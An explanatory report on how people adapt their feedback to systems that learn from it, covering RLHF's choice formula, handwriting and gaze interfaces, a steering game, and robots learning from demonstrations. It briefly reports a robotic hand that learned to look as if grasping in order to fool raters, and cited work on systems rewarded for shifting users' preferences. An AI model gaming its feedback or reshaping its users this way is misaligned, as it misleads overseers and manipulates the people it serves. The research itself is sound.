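# How People Adapt Their Feedback to the AI Systems That Learn From It

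## How human feedback trains a model, and how people adapt to it

Many AI systems learn part of their behavior from people. Paid workers tell a chatbot's developers which of two answers is better, a video service's recommender learns from what viewers watch, and a person can guide a robot's arm through a task so that the robot can repeat it. *Feedback* here means any signal from people that a system learns from, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, clicks, edits and written messages. An *overseer* is anyone who supplies feedback, whether a paid rater, a demonstrator or an ordinary user who taps a thumbs-down button.

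Many people who oversee an AI system change their behavior once they know or guess how the system uses it, and the system then learns from the changed behavior. The change can make their feedback a more or less accurate record of what they want. Which of these happens depends on the assumptions built into the system about the people it learns from, and those assumptions are easiest to see in the method developers use to train chatbots.

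### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments to learn a score for human approval, then trains a model to produce responses that score highly. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. A system tries actions, receives a number for each, and shifts toward the actions that earn higher numbers. In a video game, the number can be the game's own score, but there is no ready-made score for how tactful a reply is, so RLHF has to learn one.

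Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual three-step method for training language models. Developers first take a language model that only continues text and train it on good question-and-answer examples until it answers questions. Next, the language model writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better answer in each pair. A *reward model* learns from these comparisons to give every answer a single score, so that the answers people picked tend to outscore the ones they rejected. In the last step, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In this literature, a *policy* is the rule by which a learning system chooses its actions, and a *reward function* is a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes or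 actions to represent what someone wants. The reward model is an estimate of such a function.

In practice, developers repeat this loop, collecting new comparisons of the newly trained model's outputs and training it again, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An overseer who keeps giving feedback therefore sees a model that earlier feedback has shaped, and can notice what that feedback did.

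Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using it to train simulated robots and to play Atari games. Their contractors read a task description of one or two sentences and then compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per pair. Between half an hour and five hours of this work was enough for most of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues already used the phrase "human overseer", and they stressed that the method worked even when the raters did not understand the algorithm and so had no idea what it would do with their answers.

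RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and use other AI models as judges. The balance between human and AI judgments in the leading models is not public. Human comparisons still matter, and they now come from users as well as contractors. A ChatGPT user sometimes sees two answers side by side and picks one, and an image generator offers several pictures and logs which one the user keeps. Lambert also lists signals that people may not know they are giving, such as how long they spend on a page or whether they ask the same question twice.

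### The choice formula and the person it assumes

To learn scores from choices, the reward model needs a *preference model*: a formula for how a person's wants produce their stated choices. The usual one goes back to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, people should pick each one 50% of the time. When answer A is one point ahead, they should pick it about 73% of the time, and when it is three points ahead, about 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out, since the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change any prediction.

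Training runs the formula in reverse. For each recorded choice, the algorithm computes the probability that the current scores gave to the answer the person picked, and charges a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. Suppose the reward model has A one point ahead. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person picks B, it is 1.31, and the adjustment pushes B's score up and A's down. Over many comparisons of the same two answers the gap settles at

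r(A) − r(B) = log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the share of choices that went to A. A share of 73% yields a gap of 1, and a share of 95% yields a gap of nearly 3. So the formula turns consistency into strength. Raters who resolve to answer more uniformly will widen the gap, even if they want A no more than they did before.

This arithmetic assumes that a person has fixed wants and that their choices reveal those wants, apart from random noise. In Casper and colleagues' formal version, the human has desires consistent with some reward function, and feedback depends on that human, the example and random noise. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) likewise describes the common assumption that an unobservable true reward function generates people's preferences. The idea descends from revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they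 choose.

Researchers know that this is a simplification. In the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert points out that preferences drift during and after labeling, depend on how a question is framed, and involve many considerations that the method reduces to one number. Researchers have proposed other formulas, partly because people who judge a clip also weigh how promising its last moment looks. According to *SP3O* (2026), a paper on learning from such clips, most of the literature has kept the standard formula. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well.

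Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%, however large the score gap. This allowance accounts for slips of attention, but not for overseers who adapt by deliberately departing from their honest view, because their departures are all in the same direction. Random errors average out as the data grow, but consistent ones reinforce the wrong score in the reward model.

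### Feedback that is usable, and feedback that is right

*Legible* feedback comes in a form that the learning algorithm can use under its own assumptions. *Faithful* feedback matches what the person would want or judge after careful thought. Feedback can easily be one without the other. The contractors who compared clips in 2017 could mark a pair as impossible to compare, but the software then left that pair out of the training data, so an honest "I can't tell" was faithful but taught the model nothing. Casper and colleagues describe the reverse in an experiment on a simulated robotic hand. Raters watched flat renderings of a three-dimensional scene, and the hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it was about to grasp. The raters' judgments were legible, but they were wrong about whether the hand was about to grasp the object, and a second camera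 angle would presumably have changed the raters' minds.

For a related problem, survey researchers and psychologists use the older terms *reliability*, which is how consistently a measurement comes out, and *validity*, which is whether it measures what its designers intend. When the aim is to record a person's considered wants, valid feedback and faithful feedback are the same thing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developers also had emotional support or practical advice in mind. This rater is reliable, because they will give the same answer if shown the same pair twice, but the label does not measure what the developers think it does. Inconsistent choices, on the other hand, can accurately reflect a preference. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts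 may just have a mild preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such choices is defensible.

Ghafouri and colleagues are more worried about answers with no opinion behind them. Political scientists found in the 1960s that many people gave nearly random replies when asked the same policy question months apart, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the value-laden questions used in AI training can lead to the same behavior. In their tests on RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Pure noise would have mostly averaged out, so the inconsistent raters must have leaned in some direction. The result does not establish that the remaining raters were right, because a group can agree on a misreading. For the same reason, consistency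 checks are of limited use for judging people who have learned to be consistent.

### What changes when a person adapts

Someone who likes short answers might use a chatbot that writes long ones. They might start giving long answers a thumbs-down instead of just sighing at them. Their preference is the same, but they now express it in a form the system can use. They might go further and mark down a long answer that they thought was better than a shorter one, because they expect this to make the system write shorter answers next time. This is *strategization*: changing one's behavior to influence what a system will do later. Or they might read long answers for three months and come to like them, in which case their preference itself has changed.

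The standard formula adjusts the scores of two answers based on which one a person chose. It doesn't distinguish between people expressing their wants better, giving feedback strategically, and wanting something different. Better expression brings the scores closer to what the person wants. A strategic thumbs-down misreports the user's view of that pair of answers but may still reflect what they want from answers in general. Whether it helps depends on whether the user has correctly guessed how the system generalizes. If the person's wants have changed, their old comparisons are out of date, even if they were sincere. Clicks alone often fit all three explanations, so the better studies also ask people what they were trying to do, or vary what people know about the system and observe how their feedback changes.

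The hardest problem is that what people want can change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes preferences shifting through adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and deliberate choice, and separates an easier case from a harder one. In the easier case, the person gradually discovers a settled preference they had all along, so a system can aim at the preference they will end up with. In the harder case, the want itself changes, and there is no settled preference to aim at. Faithful feedback, as defined above, has the same problem, because a person thinking carefully may reach one verdict before the three months of long answers and a different one after them. Rating can also change the standard a person rates by, which researchers call criteria drift.

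When a user's preferences change, the AI system may be the cause. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing its users in ways they may not want, since a user who has come to like what the system does will rate it well. The paper compares eight ways to define the goal when preferences can change. Each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be of much use, and the paper suggests there may be no straightforward solution.

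### Co-adaptation, from mail filters to robots

The study of how people and machines change each other is older than RLHF. In human-computer interaction, it goes back to Mackay's 1990 MIT dissertation, *Users and Customizable Software*, which introduced the term "co-adaptive phenomena". Mackay argued that people adapt to a technology and, at the same time, adapt it to their own purposes. Researchers at the time tended to treat technology either as a fixed cause of people's behavior or as a tool that organizations shape as they please. Mackay modeled the idea on co-evolution in biology, where living things adjust to an atmosphere that they are also altering. A later essay, *From Gaia to HCI*, explains that Mackay chose a new term because co-evolution involves changes in DNA, whereas the changes between people and software happen much faster and through other mechanisms.

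The evidence came from two field studies. One followed the Information Lens, a mail-filtering program, for two years at a large corporation, where users twice redefined its purpose. The other examined how 51 staff members of Project Athena, MIT's campus computing project, customized their software. Mackay found that people customized most when they first joined and knew least about the system and how they would use it. Most then made fewer and fewer changes. People who had customized their software tended to respond to a new version by forcing it to behave like the old one or refusing to use it. The change people most often continued to make was to write an action into a settings file after noticing that they kept repeating it. Mackay's *Responding to Cognitive Overload* later presented this kind of mutual adjustment as a useful way to cope with growing complexity at work.

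Mackay's users changed their software deliberately by editing settings files, and they could open a file to see what they had done. A system that learns from feedback, as in RLHF, detects and encodes patterns in a person's behavior itself, and the person usually cannot inspect the result. The user therefore has to guess what the system has learned from their behavior, and adapts to that guess.

As machines began to learn, researchers working on robots and software agents took up the idea under several names. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, reviewed 77 studies and found that they used inconsistent terms. "Mutual adaptation" appeared in 26 studies, "co-adaptation" in 19, "co-learning" in 17, "mutual learning" in 13 and "co-evolution" in 9. Some researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. Others use "co-adaptation" for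 the phase when partners adjust to each other, and "co-learning" for both that phase and keeping up the habits that work. The prefix "co-" sometimes means "mutual" and sometimes only "collaborative". A few studies described as "mutual" examine only one side's adaptation. For example, work on a prosthetic hand that learns to recognize its wearer's movements doesn't examine how the wearer changes.

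Kumar and colleagues date the first study of mutual adaptation to 2002, when people and an animated Microsoft character played a game of guessing each other's state of mind. They date the term "co-learning" to 2015. Mackay's work predates both, but it concerned software that did not learn. The review by Kumar and colleagues covers 77 studies, but its evidence is limited because 23 had no participants to report and many of the others were small. The studies usually measured effectiveness, efficiency and accuracy. These measures can show that a person and a machine got better at a task together, but this can happen while the machine's record of what the person wants gets no better, or gets worse. In this report, *co-adaptation* means that a person and a machine each change in response to the other, whether or not either improves.

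The next nine cases begin with users of handwriting recognizers and gaze keyboards, who give feedback as a by-product of getting something done. Demonstrators, trainers, bargainers and daily users of feeds and chatbots come next. The last cases cover professional raters and evaluators, who give feedback for a living and may study the algorithm's formula or write the scoring rules themselves.

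## Handwriting, gaze typing and a steering game: users and interfaces that learn together

Someone writing on a touchscreen with a finger and the designers of the handwriting recognizer both want the right letters to appear. Every stroke is both an instruction and a training example for the recognizer. If the recognizer keeps mistaking the writer's r for a v, the writer may start to form the r differently while the recognizer is still adjusting to the old r. When the errors stop, it is hard to tell which change fixed them.

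### Handwriting as a communication channel

*Co-adaptation in a Handwriting Recognition System* (Cheamanunkul and Freund, 2014) separates the writer's contribution from the recognizer's by treating the two together as one communication channel, in the sense of Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of information. The writer encodes an intended letter as a path of the fingertip, and the recognizer decodes the path into a probability for each of the 26 letters. The channel works well if those probabilities quickly reveal the intended letter.

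Shannon's theory has a standard measure for this, *mutual information*, which counts in bits how much one thing reveals about another. When all 26 letters are equally likely, a perfect reading conveys log₂(26) = 4.70 bits. Cheamanunkul and Freund first defined the speed of the channel as mutual information divided by average writing time, but they did not use this version. Estimating it takes a great deal of data, and it gives a high score to any consistent reading, including a wrong one. A recognizer that turned every a into an o and every o into an a would get full marks, for the same reason that a rater can be reliable and still mistaken. Their working measure, the *channel rate*, instead sets a penalty for doubting the letter the writer meant:

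channel rate = (H − average of −log₂ p) / average writing time

p is the probability that the recognizer gives to the intended letter, and H is the spread of its outputs, which is 4.70 bits if it uses all the letters equally. Suppose a careful writer takes one second per letter and the recognizer gives the right letter a probability of 90%. The penalty is 0.15 bits, so the writer conveys 4.55 bits per second. A scribbler who takes 0.6 seconds per letter and gets only 50% conveys 3.70 bits per letter, but 6.2 bits per second. Cheamanunkul and Freund intended this result, because a system that requires special letter shapes can be very accurate and still waste its users' time. But the formula leaves out the time people spend correcting errors, and the scribbler would have many to correct.

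Fifteen people played a writing game on Apple devices for at least 20 sessions each, spread over several days. In each session they wrote the lowercase alphabet in random order, as fast as they could while keeping the letters recognizable, and then saw their channel rate as a score. The recognizer compared each stroke with prototypes, or representative examples of each letter. It started with prototypes from earlier writers and recomputed them to fit the player after every three to five new examples.

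To separate the writers' adaptation from the machine's, Cheamanunkul and Freund ran the recorded strokes through a simulated recognizer that kept its starting prototypes throughout. The fixed and adaptive recognizers received the same handwriting, so any gap between their scores came from the machine's learning. If the fixed recognizer's score rose over the sessions, the writers must have changed their handwriting.

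Both the recognizer's learning and the players' own improvement raised the channel rate. The adaptive recognizer had a significantly higher rate than the fixed one, although the effect of its learning tapered off after about ten sessions. Players improved even with the fixed recognizer, whose rate rose between the first five sessions and the last five (p = 0.0011). Nearly all of this gain came from faster writing (p < 0.0001), since each letter gave the recognizer no more information than before (p = 0.97). Cheamanunkul and Freund attribute the players' gain to ordinary practice.

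So the players wrote faster, but their letters became no more readable. Keeping letters equally readable at a higher speed takes some skill, since people usually write less neatly when they hurry. But the result doesn't show that players had worked out which shapes the recognizer identified most reliably. The simulation could also have missed some of their learning, because they had been writing for the adaptive recognizer, and any shapes they tailored to it might have suited the fixed one less well. Cheamanunkul and Freund therefore treat the simulated improvement as a lower bound on human learning, and say that a separate group using a fixed recognizer would have been a better comparison.

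Only the writer can fix some recognition errors. If a person's u and v have the same shape, more training will not help a recognizer that looks at one letter at a time. Cheamanunkul and Freund recommended giving users feedback when the system cannot recognize their writing, so that they know what to change.

### Typing by gaze

*X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence that people fit their input to a particular machine. It describes a typing interface for people who cannot use a keyboard. The user looks at one of eight words in a circle on the screen, and the software guesses the word from webcam images of their eyes. If the guess is wrong, the user presses backspace. X2T, short for "x-to-text", treats a backspace as a sign that it guessed wrong and the absence of one as approval, so the user trains the system just by typing.

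X2T works on top of an ordinary gaze tracker, which Gao and colleagues call the default interface. A neural network learns from the user's backspaces to predict whether the user will keep a given word after a given eye image. X2T multiplies that prediction by the default interface's probability for the word, rescales the results to add up to one, and picks a word at random with those probabilities. Suppose the default interface gives 50% to one word, 30% to a second and 20% to the other six together. If the network predicts a 20% chance that the user would keep the first word, 90% for the second and 10% for each of the others, the products are 10%, 27% and 2%. After rescaling, the second word has a 69% chance of being picked and the first has 26%. X2T can therefore correct a tracker that keeps misjudging where someone is looking, without stopping to recalibrate.

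Twelve people used both interfaces to type sentences the researchers had chosen. The two were equally accurate at first. The default interface then got worse, perhaps because people moved their heads or the lighting changed, while X2T kept its accuracy. Over 250 word selections, X2T did better for 10 of the 12 people. Participants gave correct feedback in 98.6% of interactions, deleting a wrong word or leaving a right one alone. The rate was this high partly because the sentences were chosen for them. In everyday typing, people also delete correct words because they have thought of better ones, and X2T would record those deletions as errors.

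Gao and colleagues then tested whether the users had adapted too. They trained and tested X2T on eye images recorded while people used the default interface, with a program supplying the backspaces. X2T did much worse on these images than on those recorded while people used X2T. The program's feedback was flawless, so careless backspacing cannot explain the gap. People must have produced different eye images when they typed with X2T.

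The X2T images may have been easier for any software to read. To check this, Gao and colleagues ran the default interface on the images made for X2T and found that it was less accurate on them than X2T was. They concluded that users had adapted specifically to X2T. This second comparison is weaker than the first, because an interface that keeps learning should beat a fixed one on most inputs. A better test would compare the default interface's accuracy on the two sets of images. If the X2T images were easier, the default interface should have done better on them than on the images made for it. Lighting and posture could also have differed between the two conditions. The study supports the claim that people changed their input and that the change helped X2T, but it does not identify what they did differently with their eyes. The evidence is easier to see when people adapt in words, as they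 do with chatbots.

The same reasoning applies to another of the paper's results. In a pilot study, one person with a brain implant selected words with X2T, which was right 60.7% of the time. Gao and colleagues then replayed the recorded brain signals to an older default interface, which was right 46.3% of the time. If this person had adapted to X2T, their signals would have suited X2T better than the older interface, and the comparison would overstate X2T's advantage.

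Interfaces that adapt this closely can become so specific to one person that the same feedback may be nearly useless to an interface trained on someone else. Gao and colleagues trained X2T separately on handwriting samples from different people. The samples came from an existing database, so the writers had no chance to adapt to the interface. The version trained on one person's writing identified that person's letters with 99.5% accuracy, and another person's with 3.3%.

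### Learning without error reports

Backspaces are easy to collect, but some users cannot give even that signal reliably. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, tried to do without any error reports by training an interface to maximize the mutual information between a user's commands and the changes that followed:

score = H(command) − H(command | change)

H stands for uncertainty. The first term is high when the user gives a wide variety of commands. The second is low when each change on the screen goes with a predictable command. The method assumes that people give less noisy commands when an interface is intuitive, because they do not have to guess which command will work. The first term is needed because a user who has given up and sends the same command every time is also perfectly predictable.

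The score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with how well people did their tasks, across 540,000 recorded examples of people using keyboards and gaze interfaces. Twelve people then used a perturbed mouse to move a cursor to targets. Starting from a random mapping, the method took under 30 minutes to find one that let them reach the targets faster.

This is the kind of measure that Cheamanunkul and Freund decided against for handwriting. It doesn't measure whether the user got what they meant, so a consistently wrong result can score as well as a consistently right one. Reddy and colleagues rely on people behaving more erratically when an interface is hard to use. A person who masters an awkward interface weakens that signal, because their commands become predictable even though the interface is no more natural. A correlation of 0.43 is useful when no other information is available,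 but it is low enough that there could be many such cases.

### A machine with a different goal

A handwriting recognizer is designed to get the letter right, which is also what its user wants. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025), Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden studied what people do when an adaptive machine is programmed to optimize its own objective. They ran three experiments, each with 20 new participants recruited through an online service and paid $2 for 10 to 14 minutes of play.

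Participants moved a cursor left or right, which set a number h between −1 and 1. A bar on the screen showed their cost, and the instructions told them to keep it as small as possible. The machine set a second number, m, which the screen did not show. Both costs depended on both numbers:

person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² − hm + h²

The machine's cost can also be written as ½(m − h)² + ½h². For any given h, it is lowest when the machine's number matches the person's, and it reaches zero only when both numbers are zero. The person's cost reaches zero at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7. The two goals therefore partly conflict, and where play settles depends on how each side responds to the other.

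In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can lower their own cost by changing only their own action. The person's best choice for a given m is h = m/3 − 2/15, and the machine's best choice for a given h is m = h. Only h = m = −0.2 satisfies both equations.

In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player leads and chooses an action knowing how the other will respond. If the machine immediately copies whatever the person does, the person is choosing both numbers, and their cost becomes (2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125. This is lowest at h = 0.2, so both numbers are 0.2.

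In a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader commits to a rule for responding instead of a single action, and picks the rule that will bring the other player to the outcome the leader prefers. Here the machine leads. Suppose it always sets m to 5/11 of h. For a person near zero, moving slightly to the right raises their cost at a rate of 2/15 through the term in h. It also raises m, which lowers their cost at a rate of 22/75 × 5/11, which is also 2/15. The two effects cancel, so the person can do no better than stay at zero, where the machine's cost is lowest.

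The table gives the costs at these points, along with one more outcome that the second experiment was designed to reach.

| Outcome | Person's number h | Machine's number m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leads | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
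| Person's ideal | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted m in small steps to lower its own cost, at a speed that Chasnov and colleagues varied. At the slowest setting, it stayed at −0.2. At the fastest, it copied the person's number at once. The software randomly swapped left and right between trials to make good positions harder to memorize. People settled near −0.2 with the slowest machine and near 0.2 with the fastest, as the theory predicts. The slowest machine's result, the Nash equilibrium, is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had already set the machine to its half of that equilibrium. But the shift between the two results shows that the machine's speed alone changed what people did. In theory, this shift also cut the person's cost from 0.144 to 0.080 without changing the machine's.

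People did not need to understand the machine to benefit from its being faster. A fast machine had already responded by the time they judged a position, and the bar reflected that response, so they could become the leader just by trying out positions and keeping the best. If they had instead nudged the cursor as though the machine's number were fixed, the machine's speed would not have changed where they ended up.

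In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people respond to it by playing pairs of rounds with slightly different rules and comparing the person's typical positions. It then chose the best rule for a person who responds that way. After ten updates, play should approach *consistent conjectures*, in which each side's beliefs about how the other responds are correct and each side does the best it can given those beliefs. The players' responses came to match this prediction, but their positions moved only part of the way to the predicted point. The change helped the people and hurt the machine, even though the machine had a more accurate model of the person.

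In the third experiment, the machine set m to a multiple of h, starting at 1, without modeling the person. In each pair of rounds, it tried two slightly different multiples, measured its own cost under each, and shifted toward the one with the lower cost. Over ten updates, the multiple fell toward 5/11 and people's positions moved from around 0.2 toward zero, which brought the machine close to its own optimum. At every stage, people were doing roughly the best they could with the bar they saw, yet their cost rose from 0.080 to 0.096, according to the table.

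Chasnov and colleagues report that the final positions and the machine's final cost did not differ significantly from the machine's optimum. The p-values were 0.06 and 0.07, so the evidence that play fully reached the optimum is weak. The multiple itself still differed significantly from 5/11. The paper's test statistics and effect sizes for this experiment also fit about ten data points better than the stated 20, and a smaller sample makes a real difference harder to detect. A safer conclusion is that the machine moved people most of the way to its optimum. The general result held in further versions with a different starting rule, different targets for the machine and differently shaped costs.

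### What the game implies for feedback

The participants had the same goal in all three experiments, but according to the theory their best position was −0.2, 0.2, 0.276 or 0, depending only on how the machine responded to them. Anyone who tries to infer what people want from what they do has to account for the machine's responses.

A small calculation shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose an analyst knows the person's whole cost formula except for the number multiplying h on its own, which is really +2/15. The analyst watches someone play the fast-copying machine, sees both numbers at 0.2, and assumes the person took the machine's number as given. At the person's best position, the slope of their cost should be zero:

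h − m/3 + b = 0, so b = 0.2/3 − 0.2 = −2/15

The analyst gets the size right but the sign wrong, and concludes that the person likes moving right for its own sake, when the person actually moved right because the machine would follow. The standard choice formula in RLHF also has no term for how the person expects the system to react.

But the game is very different from training a chatbot. The researchers assigned the costs, so participants' goals were clear to everyone, including the participants, and could not change. The machine used their behavior to lower its own cost, not to learn what they approve of. If the two costs had been identical, as in the cooperative games used to study how people teach robots, steering toward the machine's optimum would have helped the person too.

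Hiding the machine's actions also made strategic play difficult. A participant who noticed that the machine was testing rules could have tolerated a tall bar for a few rounds to make the 5/11 rule look bad. Chasnov and colleagues note that people could in principle reason this way, and that the machine could then respond at a higher level still, but they did not see this happen. What people can see may matter even when they aren't playing strategically. A follow-up, *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024), showed people either their current cost or a small heat map of the costs around it, and found that the display can also change where play ends up.

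### Muscle signals and the problem of telling who adapted

Burden and colleagues have since applied game theory to interfaces that read muscle activity. For *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, published in a journal in 2026, Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues had people wear electrodes on a forearm and tense their muscles to make a cursor follow a target. A program called a decoder turned the muscle signals into cursor movements and kept adjusting itself. Here both the user and the decoder were working to follow the target, and the researchers used the theory to predict how changes to the decoder would affect performance and nudge the user's behavior.

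Steering people can be in their interest. In an interview for *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026), Burden gave the example of a rehabilitation device that draws out muscle activity a therapist would find hard to ask for. Burden also described the work as making devices that adapt to people instead of requiring people to adapt to devices, but the framework does both. A patient would have good reason to ask which movements the designers are aiming for.

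Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, questions whether the experiment can establish how the users adapted. Madduri and colleagues estimated each person's strategy by fitting a straight-line relationship between events on the screen and muscle activity over successive stretches of time. They took changes in that relationship as evidence that the person had adapted. But the decoder also affects what happens on the screen. Suppose a person always reacts gently to small errors and disproportionately hard to large ones. As the decoder improves, the cursor stays closer to the target and the errors get smaller. A straight line fitted to these smaller errors will be less steep than one fitted to the earlier, larger ones, so the person will appear to have changed strategy when only the decoder has improved.

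The opposite mistake is also possible. Waggoner proves that a person whose strategy varies can produce exactly the same estimates as one whose strategy is fixed, if the variations cancel out within each stretch. The proof concerns what the data can rule out and does not show that the participants failed to adapt. Waggoner accepts that changing the decoder changed the combined behavior of person and decoder. As a remedy, Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder, unrelated to anything the person is doing, and observing how the person responds.

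The handwriting game largely avoided this problem. Players wrote the same 26 letters in every session however well the recognizer was doing, and Cheamanunkul and Freund could run the same strokes through two recognizers. A cursor task doesn't allow such a direct comparison, because each muscle movement depends on where the last one sent the cursor. *Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding* (2025) tested decoders with live users as well as on Madduri and colleagues' recordings, because live users change how they move as the decoder updates. Ma, Jiang and Nazarpour (2025) point out in *Pre-training, personalization, and self-calibration* that muscle signals can also change considerably over time in the same person. Some apparent adaptation may therefore not be learning.

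People might adapt better if they could see what the machine detects. *Visual Feedback of Pattern Separability Improves Myoelectric Decoding Performance* (2025) tested this with software that controls prosthetic arms. One group saw their gestures as clusters of points in a three-dimensional plot, with a cursor marking where the software placed their current gesture, while a control group practiced with a conventional virtual arm. People with the plot could see when two gestures were hard for the software to tell apart and try to make them more distinct. The paper reports that this feedback improved decoding.

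*Neural Control and Learning of Simulated Hand Movements* (2026) reports a similar benefit in a computer simulation, where a virtual user learned to produce muscle activity that suited an already trained decoder. Virtual users starting from scratch needed about 260 million steps to reach 95% of their best performance. When they could also observe the decoder's output, they needed about 195 million, and their peak performance rose from 94.6% to 97.8%. The size of the benefit may be different for people, who can get tired or be confused by a crowded display. But both studies let the learner see how the machine was responding to them, which Chasnov and colleagues' participants could not see.

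## Demonstrators who teach instead of simply doing the task

A person can teach a robot to make coffee by making it while the robot watches. Making it efficiently is a poor lesson, though, because the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this example in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to argue that a person who wants a robot to learn a task should often demonstrate it differently from how they would normally do it. Most algorithms that learned goals from demonstrations assumed that the demonstrator was simply doing the task as usual.

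Those algorithms use *inverse reinforcement learning*. This method reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with behavior and searching for a reward function that would explain it. Like RLHF with its choice formula, it needs an assumption about how a person's wants lead to what they do. Researchers usually assume that demonstrators do the task as well as they can, perhaps with some random error, as if no robot were there.

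### A payoff that only the human knows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced this assumption with a game of a kind that researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff, which depends on what the human wants. In the steering game, by contrast, the machine had its own costs to minimize. The human knows the reward function, while the robot knows only which reward functions are possible and how likely each one is. The human gains when the robot learns, and so has a reason to teach even though teaching is not a separate goal.

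In the paper's main example, the human wants office supplies. The human first makes two items, which can be two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A number θ between 0 and 1 describes the human's taste, and the robot starts out treating all values as equally likely:

value = θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. Someone simply doing the task would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth 1.00. A robot that assumes it is watching an expert at work can conclude only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this human. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the human 0.02 on their own turn but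 gains them 4.1 on the robot's.

If both players make only staples, the total value is 92 × (1 − θ). If both split their production, it is 51, whatever θ is. Splitting is therefore better when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.554). An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. Elsewhere in that range, the human gets more of what they want by teaching the robot to split production, even though making one of each slightly misrepresents their preference.

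Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly over ones that earn the most reward. They tested the benefit of teaching in a simulation where a program played the human on a map with several areas of high and low reward. When the program simply did the task, it went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. When it was teaching, it also visited other good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better on all three of their measures after the teaching demonstrations. But the program knew exactly how the robot would interpret each move, which a real demonstrator would not know.

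### How people behave when they are showing

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented at a conference in 2016) examined how real people demonstrate a task. Sixty people recruited online moved through a grid of colored tiles to reach a goal. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which made eight possible rules, and participants knew which rule applied. One group played only for their own points. The researchers told the other group that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this learner's points would count toward the demonstrator's bonus.

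People who were demonstrating the task took detours through several safe colors, while those just doing it took efficient routes. The demonstrators also stayed on colored tiles when white ones were available and went back and forth across the borders between safe colors. They returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. Stepping on safe tiles lost no points, so both groups earned about the same number despite the detours. In a separate experiment, people showing a partner which of three locations held a reward chose routes that ruled out the other locations early, even though arriving at the reward would have shown the partner where it was.

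Ho and colleagues explain this behavior with a theory of teaching by example, in which good teachers choose examples that separate the right answer from the wrong ones. To teach someone what "even number" means, a teacher could give 2, 2 and 2, or 2, 18 and 202. Both sets are correct, but a learner who sees the first might conclude that "even number" means the number 2. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm also recovered the tile rules better from people who were showing than from people who were doing, even though it treated both as ordinary behavior.

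### Literal and pedagogic, on both sides

If people teach, a robot might learn even more by taking their teaching into account. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when that assumption is wrong. They defined two kinds of human and two kinds of robot:

- The *literal human*, H0, simply does the task.
- The *literal robot*, R0, infers the goal on the assumption that the human is literal.
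- The *pedagogic human*, H1, chooses behavior that will inform the literal robot.
- The *pedagogic robot*, R1, infers the goal on the assumption that the human is pedagogic.

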